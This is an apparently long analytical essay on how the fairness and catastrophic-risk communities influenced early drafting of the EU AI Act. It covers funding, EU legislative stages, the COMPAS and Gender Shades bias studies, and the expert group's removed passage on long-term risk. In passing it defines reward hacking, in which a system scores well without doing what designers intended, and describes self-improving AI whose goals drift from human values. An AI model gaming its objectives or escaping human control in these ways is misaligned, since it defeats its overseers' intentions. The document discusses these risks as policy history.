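# Algorithmic Fairness, Catastrophic Risk and the Making of Early AI Law

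## Two research communities and how an EU law is made

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law on how companies and public bodies may build, sell and use AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk. A few are illegal, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet requirements before sale, and most other uses face light requirements or none.

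The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many tasks and be built into many products. It also had none for catastrophic risk, meaning large-scale harm from advanced AI, up to a loss of human control over it. Negotiators agreed rules for the most capable general-purpose models only in December 2023. Yet people who worried about catastrophic risk had been organising since at least 2015. What did they lose by playing so small a part in the early texts, and how much of it did they regain in the 2023 rules? The answers depend on who these people were, who else was in the field, and how the EU makes a law.

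### The two communities

Fairness and AI ethics advocates are researchers and campaign groups who work on AI systems already in use. They ask whom a hiring tool or a police camera treats unfairly, who is responsible for the harm, and whether anyone should deploy the system at all. The catastrophic-risk community, also called the AI safety community, is made up of researchers, funders and organisations who ask whether people will be able to control AI systems far more capable than today's, and what happens if they cannot.

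*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the different intellectual roots of the two communities. Safety research goes back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned this worry into engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Ethics research draws on critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its practitioners see a biased output as the product of unequal institutions and the data they generate, so they tend to look for remedies in law and public participation as well as in code.

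Both communities built their institutions at about the same time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The first led to an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, with more than 8,000 signatures, and the second produced a set of AI principles. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, started in August 2016, and the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI, followed in November 2017. The best-known advocate on the rights side in Brussels is EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

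The two communities have different funders. The largest funder of catastrophic-risk research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which relies on best guesses for many figures, estimates that Coefficient Giving made $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, and about $35 million for a fund financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving also supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* assured the movement's members that the new name did not change this support.

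On the rights side in Europe, seven foundations, including Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Mozilla, launched the European AI Fund in September 2020. Its first call for proposals was worth €1 million, according to Philea's *European AI Fund is launched by consortium of foundations working in Europe* (2020). The fund, now the European AI & Society Fund, has since awarded €13.6 million in 27 countries, by its own count in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), the fund's review of its field, found that its grantees relied heavily on a few donors. It named Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, and warned that a change of priorities at any of them would be damaging. American foundations have more to spend. In October 2025, ten of them pledged $500 million over five years, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity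 AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025).

Funding figures from 2025 are poor evidence of who had money while the Commission was drafting. A remark from the European fund's launch, seven months before the proposal, is closer to the period. Joost Mönks, quoted in Alliance magazine, described civil society and philanthropy as "largely absent" from the debates on digital transformation. Someone launching a fund has reason to stress the need for it, but a movement that controlled the agenda would not usually describe itself this way.

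The two communities have also quarrelled. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the dispute to different estimates of whether continued progress will make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Catastrophic-risk researchers generally expect that it will, while ethics researchers put the chance of this in the foreseeable future at negligible or nil. Their views on urgency, funding and what sort of law is proportionate follow from these estimates. Their values also differ, since catastrophic-risk researchers count the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry most of the burden.

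Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts regulators and funders from present harms, and that it suits companies which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than copyright or surveillance. Catastrophic-risk researchers answer that their critics dismiss the danger without giving arguments. Bristow and her co-authors present these portraits as stereotypes and find that the two communities have a good deal in common, including support for many of the same policies. If they are right, one community could have succeeded in Brussels without the other losing.

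Some researchers belong to both communities. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and mapped who wrote with whom. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% had work touching both fields. But 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The 51% probably overstates the overlap, because a single paper that uses both vocabularies is enough to classify an author as "mixed". The study also covers conference authors, not lobbyists. Still, the figures suggest two groups connected by a modest number of people, and a legislator who knew one group might well have met nobody from the other.

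### Why arriving early can matter

Agenda-setting means deciding, before anyone negotiates a text, which problems and solutions lawmakers will consider. There are several reasons to think influence at this stage lasts.

A law's definitions are hard to change, and a product that falls outside them carries no duties under the law, however dangerous it is. The 2021 proposal based its risk classes on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, but a model that can do almost anything has no single purpose to classify. Legal structure is even harder to change. Once lawyers have built a text around product safety, with requirements to meet before sale, a newcomer has to fit a concern into that structure or persuade lawmakers to add a separate part.

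Advisory bodies have few seats, and their members see ideas before they are settled. The Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in 2018, and Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, strongly indicated that the coming regulation would build on the group's work, according to *Activism by the AI Community*. The group drafted a passage on long-term risk and then removed it.

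Finally, later negotiators amend an existing text instead of writing a new one. Anyone who wants to add a chapter at that point needs a sponsor, a majority and usually something to offer in return. In *The origins of EU legislation*, Laloux and Delreux (2021) traced each word of 219 EU acts adopted between 2012 and 2018 to the stage where it first appeared: the Commission's proposal, the positions of the Parliament and the Council (the body of member-state governments), or the final negotiations between the institutions. Most of the text came from the Commission's proposal, and the final negotiations added little.

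A word count gives little weight to a short clause that sets a threshold, though such a clause may matter more than pages of procedure. The Commission may also write what it expects the other institutions to accept, so the origin of a sentence may be weak evidence of who wanted it. Laloux and Delreux also found that the proposal's share of the final text shrinks when the institutions are in serious conflict. Early influence on the text is therefore an advantage that opponents can reduce, as the late addition of the rules on general-purpose models illustrates.

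Researchers disagree about who gains most from the early stage. The political scientist Marcel Hanegraaff thinks companies have the advantage, because they have closer contact with the Commission and because the EU is fundamentally an economic project. He told ACES (2021), the Amsterdam Centre for European Studies, that changes are far harder to win later in the process. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* instead reports that citizen groups do better, provided that they attract media attention. *Information, politicization and reputation* (2024), a study of 158 interest groups on 65 issues, suggests why. Groups gained more influence over the Commission's agenda by demonstrating support among the people they represent than by offering expertise, except on issues that drew little attention, where the choice made no clear difference. Stevens (2024) argues that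 expertise matters more later, because the Commission needs political signals when it picks its priorities and expert knowledge when it drafts.

Applied to AI, this would have favoured rights groups at the start, because they could point to people whom AI systems had already harmed and claim to speak for them. The catastrophic-risk community had expertise, but few members in Europe and no victims to present. On Stevens's account, it had a better chance of influencing the law at the drafting stage, if it had people there.

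### From expert advice to enforcement

An EU law on AI goes through roughly eight steps, and outsiders can do different things at each one. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a running summary of the law's progress, gives the dates from the proposal onward.

| Step | When, for the AI Act | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | 2018–2019 | Apply for a seat, or brief someone who holds one |
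| White paper and consultation | 2020 | Send in answers, which the Commission publishes |
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | Comment on a finished draft |
| Council position | December 2022 | Lobby national ministries |
| Parliament position | June 2023 | Persuade members to table amendments |
| Trilogue | June to December 2023 | Reach the negotiators privately; the meetings are closed |
| Standards | Drafting began before the Act passed | Join committees through national standards bodies |
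| Enforcement | In stages after August 2024 | File complaints, comment on draft guidelines |

The Commission can choose whether to set up an expert group or publish a white paper, a document that sets out possible measures for comment, but it has to consult on a major law. It now starts with a call for evidence, which describes the problem and outlines the policy options (European Commission, *Planning and proposing law*). When it was preparing the AI proposal, it still took these steps one after another. Submitting feedback is easy, and EPHA (2025), an alliance of European public health groups, directs readers of its guide to a "provide feedback" button on the Commission's website. It is harder to know that a consultation matters and to have staff who can answer it.

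The options then go into an impact assessment. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Consultation in the EU law-making process* (2024), the Commission must carry one out before proposing any measure likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, if it has a choice of policies. The commissioners have the assessment report when they deliberate. An idea that is not among the options by this time can only go forward without official analysis. The consultation rules are under revision, and EDRi's *Safeguarding democratic lawmaking* (2026) warns that the reform could limit participation.

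Under Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the Commission then submits its proposal to the Parliament and the Council, neither of which can introduce a rival first draft. In the Council, officials from the member states go through the text in working parties, ambassadors take up what the officials cannot settle, and ministers decide. The ministers may adopt a provisional position, called a "general approach", to let the Parliament know where governments stand. In the Parliament, committees prepare amendments under a rapporteur, the member who leads work on the proposal. Two committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, and their rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

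The trilogue is the negotiation between small teams from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. *How does EU legislation come about?*, from the Belgian Foreign Ministry, notes that the result is informal and the institutions must still approve it. They usually do. EPRS (2025), the Parliament's research service, counts 89% of acts in the 2014–2019 term and 86% in the 2019–2024 term as agreed at first reading, the earliest formal stage at which a law can pass. Someone who doesn't reach the negotiators during the trilogue is therefore unlikely to get another chance to change the text. For the AI Act, the teams reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

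Work on the law continues after adoption. Many of the Act's requirements are general, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC translate them into technical specifications. A product that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply, so a technical committee can end up deciding questions such as how to test a hiring system for bias. Taking part in this process requires time and specialist knowledge, which large firms can supply more easily than campaign groups. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement, and the Commission continues to add detail to the law through guidelines and secondary legislation.

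### Three explanations for the missing rules

The simplest explanation for the absence of catastrophic risk from the April 2021 text is that nobody asked for its inclusion. The community working on the subject was small, its funders were mostly outside the EU, and its members saw their job as research. If this is right, the archives should hold few submissions on the subject and few candidates for expert seats. The community would then have missed a large opportunity, because simply taking part might have changed the text.

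Another possible explanation is that someone asked and the Commission or its advisers refused. Drafts, minutes and consultation responses would record the request and show that it was dropped. In that case, absence would have mattered less, and its effect would be harder to estimate, because more participants might have met the same refusal. It would also matter who objected, and whether they doubted the evidence, disliked the cost or wanted the space for other concerns.

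The remaining explanation is that lawmakers had nothing concrete to regulate on catastrophic risk. Officials drafting in 2019 and 2020 could examine face recognition and credit scoring, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, and there was no agreed test or threshold for a dangerous model. If this explanation is right, better access would have achieved little beyond provisions for later use, such as a power to add new kinds of system to the law.

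These explanations can be true together. A request is easier to refuse when there is no existing product to cite as an example, and people are less likely to make a request if they expect it to be refused. The passage that the HLEG drafted and removed shows that the issue was raised, though a paragraph in an advisory document is much weaker than a demand for a legal duty.

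## 2014–2019: Bias evidence reaches legislators while catastrophic-risk groups stay with research

In 2014 US Attorney General Eric Holder warned that risk scores might be injecting bias into American courts. Software calculates these scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges, probation officers and parole officers consult them. Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, to study the problem. ProPublica (2016), a non-profit newsroom, reported that the commission had no such study under way and that a bill before Congress would require federal prisons to use similar scores. ProPublica's own study, and a 2018 paper on face analysis, gave lawmakers evidence of measurable faults in existing products, while nobody could yet offer comparable evidence of catastrophic risk.

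### The COMPAS study

The company Northpointe derived COMPAS scores from 137 questions, some of which the defendant answered in person. It told ProPublica that education and employment were among the factors but kept the calculations secret, so defendants could not find out why they had received a particular score. Outsiders could still compare the scores with what defendants did afterwards.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters compared COMPAS scores with recidivism, or reoffending. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large, uses COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. They requested and received the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to criminal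 records, and counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's own guide says that supervising agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The main results, for the 6,150 black and white defendants with enough follow-up data, were these:

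| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who did reoffend, share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as dangerous about twice as often as white ones, and it wrongly marked white reoffenders as safe far more often than black ones. The choice of cut-off did not create the gap in false alarms. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the false alarm rate was 16% for black defendants and 5% for white ones, a larger ratio.

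The accompanying story compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is black, got a high-risk score, and Vernon Prater, who is white, got a low one. When ProPublica checked later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a flaw in ProPublica's data. ProPublica removed non-reoffenders with less than two years of records, because they could still reoffend within the two-year period, but it kept reoffenders whose records were just as short. This raised the measured reoffending rate to 45%, when it should have been about 36%. Correcting the flaw hardly changes the error rates by race, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, but its overall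 reoffending rate is too high.

### Why Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. The company checked whether, among people COMPAS had rated high risk, the same share of each racial group went on to reoffend. Statisticians call this predictive parity, and COMPAS did well on it, as the last row of the table suggests. Academic critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS also had a related property, calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending whatever the person's race.

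The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a score of 8 wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and wants the answer not to depend on race. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting an 8 anyway. It seems natural to ask for a score that satisfies both the judge and the defendant.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this is generally impossible when the groups reoffend at different rates. Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

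FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the score correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. Since PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the score wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people for each one it correctly flags. Multiplying these two terms gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

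Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 300 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. The false-positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The score correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not, a false-positive rate of about 17%. Although the PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

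ProPublica's own figures fit the identity. The base rate, PPV and FNR for black defendants give a false positive rate of 45%, and those for white defendants give 23%. The formula has no term for race or for Northpointe's intentions. The difference in base rates and a score that is far from perfect are enough to produce the gap.

A designer who wants equal false-positive rates must therefore give something up. In the example, lowering the first group's rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing about 74% of its reoffenders instead of 40%. If the designer instead lets the PPV differ, the same label means a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the person's group. Changing the cut-off does not help, as Chouldechova found that COMPAS's error rates were unequal across the whole range of cut-offs.

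ProPublica's complaint still had merit, because Chouldechova also worked out what happens if a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If everyone with a low score gets one penalty and everyone with a high score gets a longer one, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the gap between the penalties multiplied by the gap in how often each group is rated high risk. With ProPublica's error rates, if a high score added 100 days in custody, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 21 days more on average than white defendants who would not have. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a policy applies the same formula to everyone but disproportionately harms one group. If a high score led to extra help instead of punishment, the same gap could benefit the group rated high risk more often. Chouldechova therefore describes fairness as a social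 and ethical concept that statistics alone cannot settle.

The base rates may also be biased. ProPublica counted arrests, since nobody has a record of all crimes. Canadian researchers it cites, writing about a rival score, suggested that systematic bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of true reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the gap between the 51% and 39% base rates, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that bias. This seems to me the strongest point against Northpointe's defence, because predictive parity measured on arrests can't detect the problem.

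### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research carried out a similar audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. They first classified the faces in the photo collections that researchers used to test such software, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of another. A program that made no errors on lighter faces and got a third of the darker ones wrong would still score about 95% on the second collection, so a vendor could report excellent accuracy without noticing the failure.

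Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced collection from the portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, and no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM responded that they were improving their systems.

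The study tested how well software guesses a person's sex from official portraits. Matching a face to a police watchlist is a different task, and street footage is harder to read, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a police camera would pick out the wrong person. They do show that a low average error rate can hide a high error rate for one group, which is a reason to make vendors report accuracy for each group separately.

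### What made these findings usable in politics

Both studies involved people whom a politician could describe. The first gave Borden's name and score, and any woman with dark skin could see that the second might apply to her. Both also named the companies responsible, so a committee would know whom to call as a witness and a regulator would know whose product to examine.

ProPublica published its data and calculations, so other people could repeat the measurements. Chouldechova used them to test Northpointe's defence, and Barenstein used them to find the mistake in the sample. Officials who distrusted journalists did not have to take their word for the results. Northpointe's dispute with ProPublica may even have helped, since by the end both sides largely agreed on the numbers and were arguing about which of them mattered.

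The harm also fitted existing laws. American employment law recognised disparate impact long before anyone applied the idea to software, and the EU had prohibited racial discrimination in employment and in access to goods and services since 2000. Pennsylvania and Virginia had statutes allowing judges to use risk scores in sentencing, so legislators there had a specific provision to amend. Lawmakers could act without believing any forecast about AI, as long as they thought an old prohibition should still apply when a computer makes the recommendation.

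Campaigners spread the results in Europe. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reported the main figures and noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis. The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 cited *Gender Shades* in a footnote as an example of bias in AI. The citation shows that officials knew of the research, but it is only modest evidence of influence, because they may have used it to support a conclusion they had already reached.

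The evidence was much less helpful for deciding what a law should require. Chouldechova's identity means that vendors usually cannot equalise both false-positive rates and predictive value across groups. A law that only requires a score to be free of bias leaves the standards committees to choose between them.

### What catastrophic-risk groups produced

The catastrophic-risk community grew quickly in the same years, but it mostly produced principles, reports and research plans. The January 2017 Asilomar conference produced 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. Under one, people should plan for catastrophic risks from AI and work to reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. Under others, developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety, and researchers and policymakers should have a healthy exchange. Many signatories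 were prominent in the field, which gave the principles some moral weight. But the principles included no test or threshold and named nobody to enforce them, so they gave officials nothing to put in a law.

A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came closer to the concerns of governments by considering how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI for cyberattacks, physical attacks and political manipulation. Its 26 authors worked at institutions including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and a security company called Endgame. One, Peter Eckersley, was at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so the two communities had some overlap even then. The report mainly recommended changes to working practices, urging policymakers to consult technical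 researchers closely and researchers to take the possible misuse of their work seriously.

The most ambitious plan for policy research came from Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the Future of Humanity Institute. His *AI Governance* (2018) lists four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and competition that gradually erodes what people care about. Dafoe also asks what governments, companies and the public would need to know if a laboratory expected to reach superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. An agenda built around a hypothetical laboratory would take longer to produce draft legislation than the ProPublica study, which began with a product in use in one county.

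Dafoe acknowledged in the agenda's abstract that leaders of governments and firms "are asking for policy guidance", while scholarly attention remained negligible. He responded by calling for urgent research instead of proposing policy.

Few people were available to write one. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2018) put Dafoe's group at about a dozen people. Dafoe recalled several people at Asilomar saying that AI strategy, the study of how to handle advanced AI politically, was about two years behind technical safety research. He also repeated a story about a PhD student and supervisor who ran into each other at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, neither having known that the other was interested in AI safety.

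Funders wanted the field to grow before it took positions. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started work on AI safety in 2015. It concentrated on academic research, new institutions and training because there were few obvious interventions to support, Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. It also helped fund Dafoe's centre, along with the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, according to GovAI (2018). The community took policy seriously as a career. *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017) promoted a detailed guide to working in AI policy. People who followed that advice in 2017 would generally have needed several years to reach a position of influence.

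### The reasons for holding back

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, explained why the community was not asking for laws. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) reported a wide consensus that proposing concrete policy would be premature, apart from a few recommendations that looked sound in almost any future. He listed questions the community had not settled, including whether patent and copyright law for machine learning should be tighter, whether governments should run national AI laboratories, and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He thought work on implementing policy was mostly stalled until researchers had sorted out the underlying problems. Flynn has since marked the post as no longer endorsed, but it is still good evidence of what people in his position thought at the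 time.

Later texts support his description. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, called the difficulty "sign uncertainty," meaning that the funder did not know whether achieving a given goal would do good or harm. He showed why this discourages a donor with the example of a $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect, it is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10, and the money probably does more good elsewhere.

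In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues and had found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier. The post appeared three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

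The community really was uncertain about strict rules, and that was a reason not to ask for them. But it had little bearing on requests that would have committed nobody to such rules. Flynn himself named three recommendations he considered robust: funding safety research, committing to use AI for the common good, and avoiding arms races. The EU runs large research programmes, and asking it to spend more on safety would not have required anyone to settle the question of liability first.

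Flynn also feared that early laws would be hard to undo. He observed that it is difficult to pass the opposite of a law you recently lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. Muehlhauser raised a specific version of this worry, asking whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. He left the question open and offered no evidence for either answer. It is plausible that laws are hard to undo, and the evidence that most EU legislative text comes from the Commission's proposal supports this. But laws that other people write are equally hard to undo, and staying out of the process does not stop them from becoming permanent.

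In an immediate reply to Flynn's post, collected in *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*, klevanoff argued that delay can do as much harm as a poor recommendation, because other participants gain influence in the meantime and keep it. Early movers can also frame the subject, klevanoff added, so that officials first encounter AI as a safety problem rather than a military advantage. The commenter, who claimed an inside view of Washington, expected policymakers to take up AI soon whether or not the strategists were ready. klevanoff wanted the community to question its consensus and decide how much uncertainty it could accept, but did not call for immediate action. Another commenter suggested that people worried about general AI should first build a reputation by working on policy for existing systems, which would have put them in the same meetings as the fairness advocates.

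Dafoe told his interviewers that talking about an arms race can make one more likely, since each side has to respond to what it thinks the other believes. In 2017 Vladimir Putin had told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and media around the world repeated the remark although it came from an unscripted conversation about science projects. Dafoe advised choosing words carefully and stressing coordination, so that companies and countries do not cut corners on safety. This is a good argument against telling defence ministries that they are losing a race. It gives no reason to avoid a consultation on product safety in Brussels, and Dafoe did not claim that it did. In the same interview he said that anyone who cannot rule out a very large risk should put some policy effort into it as well as research. He also included mass surveillance through face recognition among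 the extreme risks that existing AI could already cause, which is close to what rights groups were saying.

Credibility appears mainly as advice to individuals. Muehlhauser recommended building it over many years of service, to be useful in what he called "AI crunch time", the period when the most important decisions would be made. He guessed that this period was most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060. Such patience makes sense if the period is far off, but people who wait to become credible may miss the chance to earn credibility by taking part, as klevanoff had pointed out in 2017.

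These texts contain little about the fear that campaigning would turn AI safety into a partisan cause. The closest is Miles Brundage's comment, in the notes to Flynn's post, that large new international research projects might politicise the subject more than would be ideal. Berger and Oehlsen insist on keeping the work bipartisan, but they wrote after the release of ChatGPT, when AI had become a much bigger political issue, so their essay is weak evidence of what anyone feared in 2017.

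Muehlhauser's 2021 post adds two practical reasons. The first is that the community was tiny. He estimated that a few thousand people worldwide put the long-term future first among moral causes, and that far fewer had the skills for AI governance. Since about 2015 his team had struggled to find enough good grants to make, so more money alone would not have produced a Brussels office. The second is that the community was focused on other governments. Flynn singled out the US federal government as a place to seek influence, and Muehlhauser expected officials in the United States, China and a few other jurisdictions to make many of the most important decisions. He listed the EU in a footnote alongside Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

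## 2018–2019: The EU expert group drafts a passage on long-term risk and removes it

The catastrophic-risk community had no office in Brussels, but one of its main funders, Jaan Tallinn, sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. When the group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, CSER noted that he was one of the 52 experts and that two CSER researchers had submitted advice. The group's public draft of December 2018 had included a passage warning about general AI that improves itself and loses touch with human values. Members argued over the passage until their last meeting, and the final guidelines left out the specific warning.

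### The 52 experts

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and then recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members came from 28 countries, and 44% of them were women. They had six months to produce a first draft and three more to finish it.

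Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities in the group. In slides published by the European Parliament, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and complained that only four were philosophers. The journalists Klöver and Fanta wrote *No red lines* for the German news site Netzpolitik, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch republished it in English. The article counts 26 industry representatives, including those from trade associations. It also counts four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

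These two counts do not quite match. Metzinger's three categories already add up to 52, so the three people from trade associations must be counted under academia or civil society, more likely civil society. In that case consumer and rights groups may have had about seven seats instead of ten. The digital rights group Access Now overstated the business share when it complained of a majority, because even 26 of the 52 seats is only half. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, through an employee, a trade association and the expert group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

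The group's rules made these numbers matter less. It adopted documents by consensus and could vote only if consensus failed, so industry could not simply outvote everyone else. Any member could also refuse to sign and could publish a dissenting opinion. But consensus also gives a few determined members a good chance of keeping something out, especially when the deadline is close and the organisers want every signature.

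### Section 5.5 of the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December. One section listed "critical concerns", meaning uses of AI that might violate the rights and principles in the rest of the text. The first four were identifying people without their consent, AI that people mistake for a human being, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The fifth, section 5.5, was headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

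Its argument went as follows. All current AI works within a single domain and needs trained people to specify its targets. Looking further ahead, one can imagine developments that are speculative and perhaps very improbable, but that could in some cases do very great harm. The draft gave three examples:

- artificial consciousness, meaning systems with subjective experience
- artificial moral agents, which would reach their own moral judgments and act on them
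- general AI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision

The authors concluded that Europe should keep such possibilities in view and spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them.

A footnote to the third example described a general AI that builds a more powerful successor, which builds another in turn. The resulting systems might lose their alignment with human values, even if the original designers had implemented those values carefully, because nothing would guarantee that the goals survived each round of changes. The footnote excluded current systems and systems that gradually improve by gathering experience, and included a request that researchers in the area observe safety conditions. This is recognisably the worry of the safety researchers who followed Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and a Commission advisory group published it more than two years before the AI Act proposal.

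Suppose a scenario would kill a billion people. If its probability is one in a million, the average loss is 1,000 lives, and if it is one in a hundred, the average loss is 10 million. Someone who cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth has a strong reason to spend money on research to find out. The draft weakened this case by calling the probability possibly very low and then stating, in a footnote on "black swans" (very rare and damaging events), that science cannot compute the probability of such events. A sceptical member could fairly ask how anyone would know that the research had made progress.

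The choice of examples probably hurt the passage more. The footnote on consciousness warned of machine suffering and of AI systems that might need rights, and the one on moral agents raised the concern that people might not remain responsible for decisions. These problems are different from a loss of control. Readers who think machine consciousness is a fantasy will also be inclined to dismiss whatever appears next to it. Someone focused only on catastrophic risk would have had little reason to put consciousness first.

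The proposal was also modest, since it called only for investment in understanding the risks and included no duties for developers or limits on research. Funding safety research was on Carrick Flynn's short list of robust recommendations, so section 5.5 gave the community a chance to support something its own strategists already favoured.

The group noted that its members had not agreed on how worrying any of the critical concerns were. It added a second notice to section 5.5, calling the section "highly controversial" and asking the public for views on it specifically.

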